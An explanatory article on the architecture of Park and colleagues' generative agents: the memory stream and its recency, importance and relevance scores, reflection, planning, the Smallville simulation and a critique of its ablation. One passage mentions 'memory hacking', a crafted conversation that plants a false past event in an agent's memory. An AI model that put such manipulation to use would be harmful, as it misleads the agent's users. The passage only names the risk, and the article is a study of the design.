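# The memory stream, reflection and planning architecture of Joon Sung Park's generative agents

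## Why the agents needed an architecture around the language model

Generative agents are software characters. A language model generates each character's behaviour from its surroundings and a record of its experience. Joon Sung Park, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, introduced them in 2023 with five co-authors: Joseph O'Brien, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein at Stanford, and Carrie Cai and Meredith Ringel Morris at Google. The team placed 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town that looks much like the video game The Sims, and ran the simulation for two days of game time.

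Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wanted their agents to be believable, a term that *Generative Agents* takes from earlier work on game characters, which compares the ideal to Disney's animated figures. A believable character seems to act on its own decisions, in keeping with its past and with what is happening around it. This is a lower bar than accuracy, since people watching the character only have to find it plausible. It also doesn't imply that the character has a mind, and Park and colleagues note that when they describe an agent as going somewhere or doing something, they are using shorthand and do not mean human-like agency.

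The difficulty was keeping this up for days. A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. It has learned which words tend to follow which from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. On its own it carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so anything that should influence the output has to be in the prompt. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. For GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Park worked with in 2022, the limit was roughly 8,000 characters, or about 1,300 English words. The team used a newer model in 2023, but the full record of one Smallville character's experience did not fit into its window either, and the team thought that so much text would distract the model even if it did fit.

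### Earlier believable characters

Most game characters in 2023 still followed rules written by hand. In a finite-state machine, for instance, the designer lists the states a character can be in (patrolling, chasing, asleep) and the events that move it from one to another. Such rules are simple to build, and series such as Mass Effect and The Sims use them to produce basic social behaviour. But the designer has to foresee every situation, which Park and his co-authors considered hopeless in a town where any character may meet any other and pass on any news. A character also can't carry out a procedure that nobody wrote for it.

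Reinforcement learning removes the need to write behaviour by hand. A program tries actions, receives a reward for good results and gradually learns which actions produce them. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used this method to reach superhuman play in the competitive games StarCraft and Dota 2. Those games have winners, so the reward is easy to define. It is much harder to define a reward for believable everyday behaviour, such as spending a morning working behind a pharmacy counter.

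Generative agents most closely resemble cognitive architectures, which go back to the AI pioneer Allen Newell. Soar is the best known. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a set of "fixed computational building blocks" for agents with abilities close to those of humans. Park explained to his Stanford students in *Cognitive Architectures* that Soar treats all goal-directed behaviour as a search through possible states, selecting one operator at each step and applying it to the current state. Programmers used Soar to build opponents for a first-person shooter and simulated pilots for air-combat training. These agents had short-term and long-term memories and ran in a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, and Park's design follows the same outline. Park and colleagues considered the earlier agents limited because people had to write their procedures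 by hand in symbolic form, and the agents had no other source of behaviour.

These are all the authors' own judgments of rival methods. They did not test a generative agent against a Soar agent or a rule-driven one. Park and Bernstein gave similar accounts of the field's mood elsewhere. In Stanford HAI's article *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), Park said that researchers had given up on believable human-like agents about ten years before because the problem was too hard. Bernstein, in *Generative Agents*, a talk with the same title as the paper, dates the retreat of behavioural simulation further back, over a quarter of a century, and blames simulations that could not capture how complex and contingent human behaviour is.

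### Personas without a past

Park tried again because he thought language models should contain a good deal of human behaviour, having learned from social media, Wikipedia and other traces of what people do and write. In a 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Simulation*, he recalled that realistic behaviour would pop out "if you poke at the right angle", meaning with the right prompt. A model asked only for a social media post writes an advertisement or a generic update on somebody's life. The result is much more lifelike when the prompt describes a specific person in a specific situation.

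The team first built on this in *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to show designers of online communities what might happen once people joined. A designer wrote down the goal and rules of a planned Reddit forum and about ten personas, each a name and a short phrase, such as Yuna Kim, "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 expanded the ten personas into a thousand, then wrote their posts and replies. To test the results, the team generated versions of 50 real forums that had opened after GPT-3's release and showed people pairs of conversations, one real and one generated. People mistook the generated conversation for the real one in 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

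A name and a phrase were enough to generate a plausible comment, but not to simulate a life. The prompt for each reply contained the persona's phrase, the description of the community and the thread so far. When a thread grew too long, the system cut its earliest posts. The prompt included nothing the persona had written in other threads. Park's lecture slide on the next step reads: "We remember and make sense of our experiences. Prompt-based agents alone cannot."

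GPT-3 had also been an obstacle. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, another 2026 interview, Park said the model was "very janky" and did not follow instructions. To make it stop at the end of a comment, the 2022 system had to format the prompt as a fragment of a web page and wait for the model to produce the closing tag. Park said that instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, then made it possible for agents to reason about their own memories.

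Park has since narrowed the premise, arguing that web text mostly records what people say and much less of what they do, and that prompting alone cannot compensate for this. He has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of general models, because he now runs Simile, a company he founded with Liang and Bernstein that sells simulations of customers and builds its own models for the purpose. The lack of behavioral data is a serious problem for predicting how real shoppers will act, but it matters less in Smallville, where the characters only had to convince an onlooker.

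### From a biography to a loop

"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" (2023) argued that a language model can produce behaviour without such an architecture, but the character may ignore its past experiences, miss important inferences and lose coherence over time. The architecture has a part for each of these problems. A memory stream lists, in plain language and with time stamps, everything the agent has perceived, concluded and planned, and retrieval picks out the entries relevant to the present moment. Reflection draws general conclusions from the entries, and planning lays out the agent's day.

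Before the first morning, the system fills each character's memory stream from a single paragraph that the authors wrote about that character. The one for John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper, describes his work, his wife and son, his neighbours and a colleague with whom he likes to discuss local politics. The system splits the paragraph at its semicolons, which gives John ten separate memories. Nearly every one opens with his full name, so it makes sense by itself. At first these memories alone determine what he does, but his behaviour can drift away from the paragraph as new records accumulate.

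In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture from the same Stanford course, Park (2024) follows the café owner Isabella Rodriguez through one cycle of the loop. The game server sends her agent information about the characters and objects within a set visual range: Maria is chatting with Klaus, a chair is empty, Giorgio is playing the piano. Each goes into her memory stream as an observation. The stream does not filter out trivia, and on Park's slide the line about the piano appears three times in a row.

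When someone asks Isabella what she is excited about, the system scores her memories against the question and passes the highest-scoring ones to the language model. Part of the score comes from comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The memory of the empty chair scores too low to be included. The retrieved memories are that she is planning a Valentine's Day party, ordering decorations and looking up ideas. The model can use these to produce a plan (decorate the café this afternoon), an action (walk to the grocery shop for supplies) or a reflection (she enjoys organising events and making people feel welcome). The system also adds plans and reflections to the stream, so it can retrieve them later.

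The model outputs each action as a sentence, which the server turns into movement on the map. If Isabella is making espresso, another query to the model changes the coffee machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee". Any agent close enough perceives the change at the next time step, and its system then prompts the model to decide whether the character should continue with its plan or react.

Everything in this loop is in ordinary language because the model handles it well. Park told Latent Space that the team had considered storing memories in a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) or training a special model, but decided to put everything in a text file. This means the system must constantly translate between the town and text. The server stores Smallville as a tree of areas and objects, and a stove under a kitchen in the tree becomes "there is a stove in the kitchen" in the prompt.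 Using text also lets anybody intervene by typing. When a user changes the status of Isabella's stove to "burning", she goes to turn it off and makes her breakfast again. Park concedes that finding and making sense of the right lines in a very large amount of text takes a lot of work.

### Two days in Smallville

The full test ran all 25 agents together for two game days on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT. At the start, only Isabella knew about her party, and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. At the end, Park and colleagues asked every agent about both. Thirteen agents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. The researchers searched the memory stream of each agent that said yes and found the conversation in which it had heard the news.

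Acquaintance spread further than either piece of news. The authors counted two agents as connected if each knew of the other, and calculated the network's density, the share of possible connections that exist:

density = 2 × connections ÷ (agents × (agents − 1))

The density of the network of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs, so the number of connected pairs rose from about 50 to about 222. Knowing of someone is a weak tie. Six of the 453 answers about other agents, or 1.3%, were made up.

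Of the 12 agents invited to the party, five came to the café. In interviews, three of the seven who stayed away cited conflicts, among them the painter Rajiv, who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four expressed interest in the party but had not put it in their schedules for the day. They do not seem to have forgotten it, since they could talk about it when asked.

"We didn't design anything at a societal level," Park told Stanford HAI. That is fair, although the researchers did write the intention to hold a party into Isabella's biography and a crush on Klaus into Maria's. Nobody scripted the invitations, Maria's help with the decorations or her asking Klaus to come as her date. The underlying model may also have contributed. Instruction tuning seems to have made the agents polite and very agreeable. When other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional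 networking event to her party, she rarely said no, and she later professed an interest in English literature. Characters like that are probably good at passing on invitations. The researchers report one run of the town, with one model and the whole architecture in place, so its figures can't be used to separate the architecture's contribution from the model's. To test the architecture's contribution, they interviewed agents with parts of the system switched off.

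Some of the agents' odd behaviour came from how their world was described. The college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but agents walked in on each other, apparently because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several. The authors suggested calling it a "one-person bathroom" instead. A few agents entered shops after closing time. Others learned that the town had a bar and began to have lunch there instead of at the café, which suggests that as the agents' memories grew, they also had more ways to choose badly.

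The two game days took several real days to simulate and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. GPT-4 existed, but OpenAI was still offering API access by invitation only. Park and his co-authors expected newer models like GPT-4 to improve the response to each prompt. They thought the basics of the architecture, which they listed as memory, planning and reflection, would "likely remain the same".

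## How the memory stream records and retrieves experience

The memory stream is a list of memory objects. Each one contains a plain-language description, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. The most basic kind is the observation, an event that the agent perceived directly. During a shift at Hobbs Cafe, Isabella might record four observations: she is setting out the pastries, Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, the two of them are talking about a Valentine's Day party, and the refrigerator is empty. An agent therefore observes its own actions as well as other characters and nearby objects. In the samples that Park showed his students, the time stamps run to the second, and a busy room produces several entries with the same time. When the system selects memories for the prompt, it considers reflections and plans along with observations.

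The system keeps an agent's knowledge of places separately, in a private copy of part of the town's tree of areas and objects. This copy initially covers the agent's home, its workplace and the shops it often visits, and it grows as the agent enters new areas. It can go out of date because the system updates an area only when the agent is there to see it.

### Selecting instead of summarising

In 2023, the full memory stream was too long for the model's context window, and including all of it might also have distracted the model. Some models now accept a million tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one), but distraction remains a risk. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) notes that models still tend to lose information in the middle of a long text.

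One alternative to retrieval is to have the model summarise all of an agent's experiences. Park and colleagues give the example of asking an agent, Isabella, "What are you passionate about these days?" Working from a summary, she talked about collaborating on events and projects and keeping the café clean and organised. With retrieval, she talked about making people feel welcome and included, and about planning events with a good atmosphere, such as the Valentine's Day party.

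The first answer is probably bland because a summary of all Isabella's memories has to include whatever fills most of her day, which is running a café. Retrieval uses the question to select memories, so it can leave out routine café work. This is only one example, and none of the agents in the team's later interviews worked from a summary, so the experiments did not measure how much retrieval improves on summarising.

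### The three scores

"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" notes that there are many ways to score memories against the present situation. It uses three scores that worked well together in its setting.

Recency keeps the events of the last few minutes or hours in play. It starts at 1 and falls by half a per cent with every game hour:

recency = 0.995^(game hours since last access)

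The system measures a memory's recency from the last time it retrieved that memory, so a childhood memory retrieved an hour ago is as recent as an event that happened an hour ago.

An importance score separates trivial memories from significant ones. When the system creates a memory, it prompts the language model to rate how poignant the memory is likely to be, from 1 (purely mundane, like brushing teeth) to 10 (extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance). The model rated "cleaning up the room" 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" 8.

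Poignancy is an odd measure of importance. A shop's closing time is not poignant, but an agent who needs milk should remember it. The prompt printed in the paper also includes only the rating scale and the memory, not the agent's identity or goals. The rating never changes, so if Isabella notices an empty refrigerator on an ordinary morning, the memory keeps its low rating even after she decides to cater for a party. *MEMOIR* (2026), which proposes adjusting such ratings as an agent uses its memories, describes Park's importance term as static.

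The ratings also cost money because every new memory needs one. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the three scores to agents that repair software, asking the model to rate how relevant an item would be to the rest of the task. Over eight tasks, the system made 285 calls to the model for ratings and 198 for the agent's work.

Relevance depends on the query. If a student is discussing with a classmate what to study for a chemistry test, memories of the teacher should score high and memories of breakfast low. The system computes an embedding for each memory and another for the query, then takes the cosine of the angle between them:

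relevance = (memory · query) ÷ (length of memory × length of query)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A query can be a user's question, but the system also generates its own. When one agent notices another, for instance, the system runs one query about their relationship and another about what the other agent is doing.

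These three scores have different ranges, and importance would swamp the others if the system simply added them. It therefore applies min-max scaling to each score, which gives the lowest value among the memories 0 and the highest 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The final score is a weighted sum:

total = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues give all three weights as 1 in the paper, so a total score can range from 0 to 3. The system then takes the highest-ranked memories that fit in the context window.

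### An invented example

Suppose somebody asks Isabella about the party, and she has only three memories. Each cell of the table shows the original score followed by the scaled score. The numbers are made up.

| Memory | Last access | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the refrigerator is empty" | 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B: "Maria agreed to help decorate" | 24 hours ago | 0.887 → 0.48 | 6 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 1.80 |
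| C: "Isabella is planning the party" | 48 hours ago | 0.786 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 2.00 |

The scaled recency of Maria's promise is (0.887 − 0.786) ÷ (0.995 − 0.786), or about 0.48. Its total uses the unrounded scores. If the prompt has room for two memories, it includes Isabella's plan for a party and Maria's promise to help, but not the memory about the refrigerator.

The ranking is sensible, but scaling magnifies small differences in recency. Before scaling, recency takes about 138 game hours, or nearly six days, to fall by half, and after Smallville's full two days it is still 0.79. Scaling stretches this narrow band to the whole range from 0 to 1, so in the example a difference of 47 hours counts for as much as the difference between an importance of 1 and an importance of 8. The exact rate of decay matters very little over two days. With 0.99 in place of 0.995, the scaled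 recency of Maria's promise would be 0.45 instead of 0.48, and that of the other two memories would not change.

A memory's total also depends on which other memories are in the pool. Say Isabella has a fourth memory, "the bed is unmade", with a last access 24 hours ago, an importance of 1 and a cosine of 0.40. It has nothing to do with the party and comes last, with a total of 0.48. But it lowers the bottom of the relevance scale from 0.70 to 0.40, which raises the scaled relevance of Maria's promise from 0.60 to 0.84. Her promise now totals 2.04 and moves into first place, ahead of the memory of Isabella planning the party, which stays at 2.00. The refrigerator memory rises from 1.00 to 1.60.

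Retrieving a memory can also raise its score in later retrievals, because recency is measured from the last access. If the system retrieves the two party memories from the original three and somebody asks the same question an hour later, those two are one hour from their last access and the refrigerator memory is two. Their recency scores are 0.995 and 0.990, a small difference that scaling turns into 1 and 0. The total score for the memory of Isabella planning the party rises to 3.00 and the score for Maria's promise rises to 2.31, while the refrigerator memory falls from 1.00 to 0.

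People also find it easier to recall what they have recently recalled, so this may help an agent stay on a topic. But a memory may stay near the top mainly because it was there before. *Measure Before You Manage* reports a related fault in an earlier version of its own software for coding agents. The software reset an item's access time whenever it put the item into the prompt, whether or not the agent had any use for it, so access times showed what the software had displayed and were a poor guide to what the agent needed. When the researchers adapted Park's scores, they stopped counting this automatic inclusion as an access.

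Because the formula adds the scores, a memory that is both the most recent and the most important gets 2.00 even if it has the lowest cosine of all and so scores zero for relevance. That ties it with the best memory in the table. If a character has just been through a break-up, that memory may well be in the prompt when a neighbour asks about groceries. This might suit a believable character, though it would be a nuisance in an assistant. The published formula also sets no minimum score, so the system will fill the available space with poor matches if it has no good ones.

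### The released code

The paper weights the three scores equally, but the simulation code that the team published does not. Its retrieval function, in retrieve.py, gives each score a weight of 1 and then multiplies recency by 0.5, relevance by 3 and importance by 2. Sheverev and colleagues leave out these multipliers when they describe the released weights as all 1. They add that the scheme works well enough that most retrieval-based memories still use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, follows the paper and sets every weight to 1 in an exercise for students, which uses a modified copy of the code.

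The paper's formula does not cover the case where every memory has the same value on one score, such as importance. The highest value minus the lowest is then zero, so the scaling would divide by zero. Mesa-LLM, a software library for simulations with language models, handles this case in *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*. Its scaling function, modelled on the one in retrieve.py, gives every memory the midpoint, 0.5, so only the other scores affect the ranking.

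The adaptation for coding agents in *Measure Before You Manage* uses the same unequal weights as retrieve.py. With those weights, the unmade bed would cause no problem in the invented example, where the memory of Isabella planning the party would total 5.00 and Maria's promise 4.19. But heavier weights on relevance and importance also make the system depend more on the embeddings and on a single rating by the model. Park and colleagues do not report comparing different weights, and they left tuning the three scoring functions to future work.

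### What the agents forgot and made up

Retrieval often worked. Abigail Chen, an animator, could describe her acquaintance Rajiv Patel as enthusiastic about poetry and artwork, while a version of her without access to her observations denied knowing him. But when the researchers asked Rajiv about the local election, he said he hadn't been following it too closely, even though his memory stream contained a conversation in which he heard that Sam Moore was running.

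When asked about Isabella's party, Tom Moreno said he was "not sure if there is a Valentine's Day party", but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, if one was happening. Park and colleagues explain that the system had retrieved his intention to talk to her there but not his memory of hearing about the party.

The formula helps explain this kind of mistake because it scores each memory separately and doesn't make the system fetch the memory that another one presupposes. Tom's intention mentions Isabella, the party, the election and Sam, so it may have matched the question well or had a high importance rating. The paper includes the agents' answers but not the scores behind them, so this is only a guess, as is any explanation of Rajiv's lapse.

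The researchers found that choosing the most relevant memories became harder as the stream grew, though two game days are a short test of this. Their interviews tested retrieval only indirectly, because evaluators ranked answers by believability. A busy painter's answer that "I haven't been following the election" could seem believable even if the agent had failed to retrieve a relevant memory. *Assignment 1* in Park's later Stanford course tests retrieval more directly. Students write the three scoring functions, load a set of memories into an invented character, and record the ten memories their system retrieves for each question. Full marks for retrieval require 80% of these to match a list the teachers prepared. An optional exercise asks for the two paragraphs out of twelve that are useful for baking a vanilla cake, and deducts a tenth of a point for each irrelevant one.

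Better retrieval would not have prevented some of the agents' errors, because the language model added details that were in no memory. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was running for mayor, but she added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which the two had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto told the researchers that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. The language model had learned about the 18th-century economist of the same name from its training text. Park and colleagues call these additions embellishments, and found them more typical than outright invention, which was rare. An agent that failed to retrieve an event would usually admit that it didn't remember.

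False information could also enter through the memory stream. Park and his colleagues warn of "memory hacking", in which someone uses a carefully constructed conversation to convince an agent of a past event that never happened. The stream records what the agent hears, and the three scores measure how recent, important and relevant a memory is, but not whether it is true. The team did not test how easily such an attack would succeed.

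## How reflection and planning work, and what removing them did

Retrieval can only return what is already in the memory stream, so an agent that stores only observations has no general conclusions to retrieve. Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with Klaus Mueller, a sociology student writing a paper on gentrification. A user asked Klaus which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he picked Wolfgang, his neighbour in the college dormitory, because he had run into Wolfgang most often. But the two only met in passing. Maria Lopez was a better choice because she also puts a lot of effort into research, though in a different field.

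No single observation records that Klaus is passionate about research or that Maria shares this passion, so ranking observations cannot retrieve either fact. After the system inferred and stored both facts, Klaus chose Maria.

### From events to conclusions

A reflection is a memory that holds a conclusion of this kind. The system adds up the importance ratings of the events an agent has recently perceived and starts a round of reflection when the sum passes 150. Agents in Smallville reflected two or three times a day. Ratings range from 1, for events such as brushing teeth, to 10, for events such as a break-up, so an eventful day produces more reflection than a quiet one.

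In each round of reflection, the system gives the language model the 100 most recent records in the stream and prompts it for the three most salient general questions that those records could answer. For Klaus, these included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is. It then uses each question as a query for the retrieval function, which can also return older reflections. The system numbers the retrieved memories and prompts the model with "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" The model has to list the statements that support each insight. For example, it generated the insight that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The system saves this insight in the memory stream with pointers to the four memories.

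*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes both steps as summarising. The first reduces 100 records to three questions, and the second produces a summary with citations. This is a fair description, and it may explain why reflections are less bland than the summary of Isabella's whole life, which focused on keeping the café clean. The questions come first, so the second step only has to summarise memories relevant to one of them.

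Since retrieval can return earlier reflections, the system can also base new reflections on old ones. Park and colleagues depict the result as a tree, with Klaus's observations at the bottom, more abstract statements above them, and at the top the conclusion that he is highly dedicated to his research.

Mistakes can also spread up the reflection tree. The model writes both the insight and its citations, and the published procedure doesn't check whether the cited memories support the insight. Suppose Maria listens politely while Klaus talks about gentrification, and the model infers that she wants to write about it too. This inference enters Klaus's stream alongside what he actually saw. A later round of reflection can cite it as evidence that the two should write a paper together, and that conclusion stays in the stream even if Maria then says she isn't interested. The citations would help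 a person trace the error back to the conversation, but the system doesn't use them to withdraw anything. Park and colleagues do not report how many reflections were wrong.

### Planning the day

Planning addresses a different weakness, which is that actions can be plausible individually but implausible in sequence. When the team gave the model Klaus's background and the time of day and prompted it for his next action, he ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. With a plan, he had lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon, worked on his paper in the library at 1:00 and walked in the park at 3:00. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of planning, because the first prompt seems to have contained no record of the earlier lunches. A memory of the first lunch might have prevented the second without a plan.

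Each entry in a plan has a place, a start time and a duration. For example, Klaus plans to read and take notes at the desk in his dormitory room for 180 minutes from 9:00.

The system plans from the top down. Eddy Lin, the pharmacist's 19-year-old son, is studying music theory and working on a composition for a class. The prompt for his day contains his name, age and traits, a short description of what he is doing in life, and a summary of the previous day. It ends with the words "Here is Eddy's plan today in broad strokes" and the number 1, and the model continues from there. The system then breaks the result down twice:

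| Level | Part of Eddy's plan |
|---|---|
| Five to eight broad chunks | Classes from 10:00, composition from 1:00 to 5:00, dinner at 5:30 |
| Hours | 1:00, brainstorm ideas for the composition; 4:00, take a break before revising it |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 4:00, eat a snack; 4:05, take a short walk; 4:50, tidy the workspace |

The fine detail in a plan makes the agent more believable. An artist who gathers materials, mixes paint, takes breaks and cleans up is more convincing than one who paints for four hours without moving. The system writes only the broad outline in advance and works out the details for the near future just before the agent needs them. Plans often change, which would waste any work the model had already done on later steps.

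The system also uses retrieval to write the description of Eddy in the prompt. It runs three queries, about his core characteristics, his current daily occupation and his feeling about his recent progress in life. It summarises the results of each and adds his name, age and traits. Many prompts include this description, so the system keeps a copy and renews it at regular intervals.

A reflection that ranks high for "core characteristics" can enter this summary, which goes into the planning prompt, so it can influence the agent's whole day. According to his summary, Eddy wants to spend more hours on his composition, and he plans to work on it all afternoon. A mistaken reflection could shape the day in the same way.

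The planning prompt printed in the paper has no separate place for appointments, so an invitation can influence the next day's outline only if it appears in the agent's summary or the summary of the previous day. Feng and colleagues note that the paper doesn't explain how the system produces the summary of the previous day. The lack of a separate place for appointments may be why four of the agents Isabella invited expressed interest in her party but never scheduled it, though the paper doesn't trace the cause.

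### Reactions and conversations

A new observation can interrupt an agent's plan, but an ordinary one, such as a painter seeing an easel, normally does not. In the paper's main example, Eddy's father John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The system retrieves and summarises John's memories that Eddy is his son, is working on a composition, and likes to walk there when thinking about music. The model's output is that John could ask Eddy about the composition. The system then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and, because the reaction involves another agent, generates a conversation.

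The system writes the conversation one line at a time. John's first line draws on his summary, his memories of Eddy and his intention to ask about the music. Eddy treats this line as a new event, and may or may not react to it. If he does, the system retrieves his memories of John and generates a reply from these and the dialogue so far. The exchange continues until one of them decides to end it.

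Eddy's reply therefore draws on his own memories and what John has said aloud, but not on John's private memories, so news in Smallville could spread only if somebody mentioned it. Park and colleagues suggest generating both sides in a single prompt to save time, but that would probably make it harder to keep one agent's knowledge out of the other's lines.

Every action also needs a location. The system lists the areas the agent knows and prompts the model to choose the most suitable one, preferably the agent's current area. It repeats this for the rooms and objects inside. For Eddy's walk, the model chooses the Lin family's house and then its garden, and ordinary game software moves him there.

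### Where the behaviour broke down

The location prompt helps explain some of the odder scenes in Smallville. The list in Eddy's prompt gives only names: his house, a park, two shops, the café and the pub. It doesn't include opening hours, so nothing in it would keep an agent out of a shop after it closes at about 5 pm. The pub is listed next to the café and may look just as suitable for lunch. The name "dorm bathroom" doesn't indicate that the room holds only one person. A more detailed plan would not have supplied this information.

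Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made Isabella increasingly enthusiastic about other agents' ideas and gave the characters stiff manners. Mei Lin, for example, often greeted her own husband formally and ended their conversations with "It was good talking to you as always."

The architecture may have made this agreeableness last. When Isabella accepts the idea of a Shakespeare reading, her acceptance becomes an observation. Reflection can turn it into an interest in literature, which the agent summary can then present as part of her character. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't print the records behind her answers. Klaus's interests may have shifted too. When he introduced himself, he mentioned only sociology, social justice, different perspectives and gentrification. Asked what inspired him most, he named topics that sound like his neighbours' interests: local politics,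 medication development, mathematical patterns in nature and Abigail's art project.

Tom Moreno bluntly told Isabella that he didn't like Sam Moore, the candidate for mayor. But John told a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and Yuriko had all agreed to vote for Sam. The paper doesn't date the two statements, so Tom may have changed his mind, or John may have made up the agreement.

Agents built on later models have also lost their roles in conversation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents with assigned roles. Depending on the model and setting, up to 70% of conversations ended with an agent mirroring its partner instead of pursuing its own goal. The rate was 32.8% for advanced reasoning models. The problem appeared as conversations grew longer, from about seven turns, so it can occur without days of accumulated memories.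 Having the agents give structured responses at certain points reduced the rate to 9%.

### The ablation

The researchers ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. At the end of a two-day run, they asked the agents 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. Each agent answered with its full memory stream and again with some or all of its memories switched off. For a human baseline, crowdworkers watched a replay of the agent's life and answered in its place.

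One hundred other people each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memory stream, and saw one question from each category with the answers from all five conditions. They ranked the conditions from most to least believable. The team converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Microsoft Research developed to match Xbox players.

| Condition | Observations | Plans | Reflections | Rating |
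|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | yes | yes | yes | 29.89 |
| No reflection | yes | yes | no | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | yes | no | no | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | – | – | – | 22.95 |
| No memory of any kind | no | no | no | 21.21 |

All the differences between pairs of conditions were statistically significant, except between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. Park and colleagues concede that the crowdworkers did not represent the best that people can do, so the results don't show that the agents were more convincing than a good actor or novelist would have been.

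Reflection helped Maria answer a question about what to give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked, despite their many interactions. With them, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition, because he was interested in it.

A higher TrueSkill rating means a better chance of winning a comparison, so the ratings can be converted into probabilities, which are easier to interpret. The five ratings average 25.3, close to the usual starting value of 25, so the team probably used the standard settings. If so, the full architecture would beat the version without reflection in about 69% of comparisons and the version without any memory in about 93%. These percentages are calculated from the ratings and do not appear in the paper.

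Park and colleagues report a standardised effect size of d = 8.16 between the agents with no memory and the full architecture, which they describe as eight standard deviations. They appear to have divided the difference between the two average ratings by TrueSkill's σ, which measures the remaining uncertainty in a rating. The usual divisor is the spread among individuals, and a d of eight would then mean that the two groups hardly overlap. According to Microsoft Research, σ usually shrinks with every match, so more evaluators would have produced a larger d even if the agents' answers had been no more believable.

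The figure also doesn't match the published ratings. The average σ of the two conditions is 0.71, which gives:

(29.89 − 21.21) ÷ 0.71 ≈ 12.2

The published value matches a different comparison, between the agents without reflection and those with no memory, where the average σ is 0.695:

(26.88 − 21.21) ÷ 0.695 ≈ 8.16

The authors probably used the wrong row. The corrected number is larger, but it is no better as a measure of how much the architecture helped.

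### What the test could and couldn't separate

The team removed the parts cumulatively, so the gaps between the ratings don't isolate the value of each part. Removing reflection lowered the rating by 3.01 points, removing planning as well lowered it by another 1.24, and removing observation too lowered it by another 4.43. No condition had reflections without plans, so the 1.24 points measure the loss of plans only for an agent that had already lost its reflections. Planning could be worth more when reflections are there to shape the plans, or less if reflections can partly make up for missing plans.

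In *CitySim*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) removed only planning from a simulation of 1,000 agents in Tokyo. Without recursive planning, the agents' human-likeness scores on a five-point scale fell from 4.37 to 3.72 for daily activities and from 4.09 to 3.65 for reactions to events. This suggests that planning matters in its own right, but it doesn't show how much planning mattered in Smallville, because CitySim's agents also have needs, beliefs and long-term goals. The scores came from GPT-4o, and a smaller version of it ran the agents. Bougie and Watanabe warn that language models tend to favour text in their own style.

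Every agent in the Smallville test had also lived through the two days with the full architecture, whatever condition it was later interviewed under. An agent interviewed without reflections still had observations and plans that reflections had helped to produce. Park and colleagues therefore call their estimates conservative. They didn't run a separate simulation for each condition because the agents' lives would have diverged and become hard to compare. This is reasonable, since an agent that had eaten three lunches in a row would have had a different day to describe. But nobody measured how much worse the other versions would have done over two days of their own.

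The interviews also tested what agents said, while planning is mainly meant to keep their actions in order. Klaus could describe his afternoon sensibly and still eat lunch three times. When asked what he would do if the bathroom was occupied, he said he might wait or look for another one, but in the town itself, some agents walked in on each other. The interview question stated the problem, whereas an agent in the dormitory had to realise that another person's presence was a reason to stay out. Some other questions, such as what to do about a burning breakfast, hardly require memory.

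Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested this gap between answers and conduct directly. They surveyed agents about their opinions and then had them discuss the topic in pairs. Agreement fell from 3.76 to 1.90 on a five-point scale as opinions diverged, as one would expect of people. But when the researchers instructed both agents to take a strong stance, agreement rose by 0.20 points even among the most opposed pairs. The individual conversations looked human, and the problem appeared only when the researchers compared them with the survey answers. The study covered nine fairly small open models, so stronger models may do better.

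Park and his co-authors set out to make their agents believable, and ranking answers is a fair way to test that. Such evidence is weaker support for simulations meant to predict what real people will do. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on such simulations and found that 15 relied solely on subjective judgments of this sort. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that people may use simulators to guide policy when researchers have only checked that the text sounds plausible.

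## How later agent memory systems used and changed these ideas

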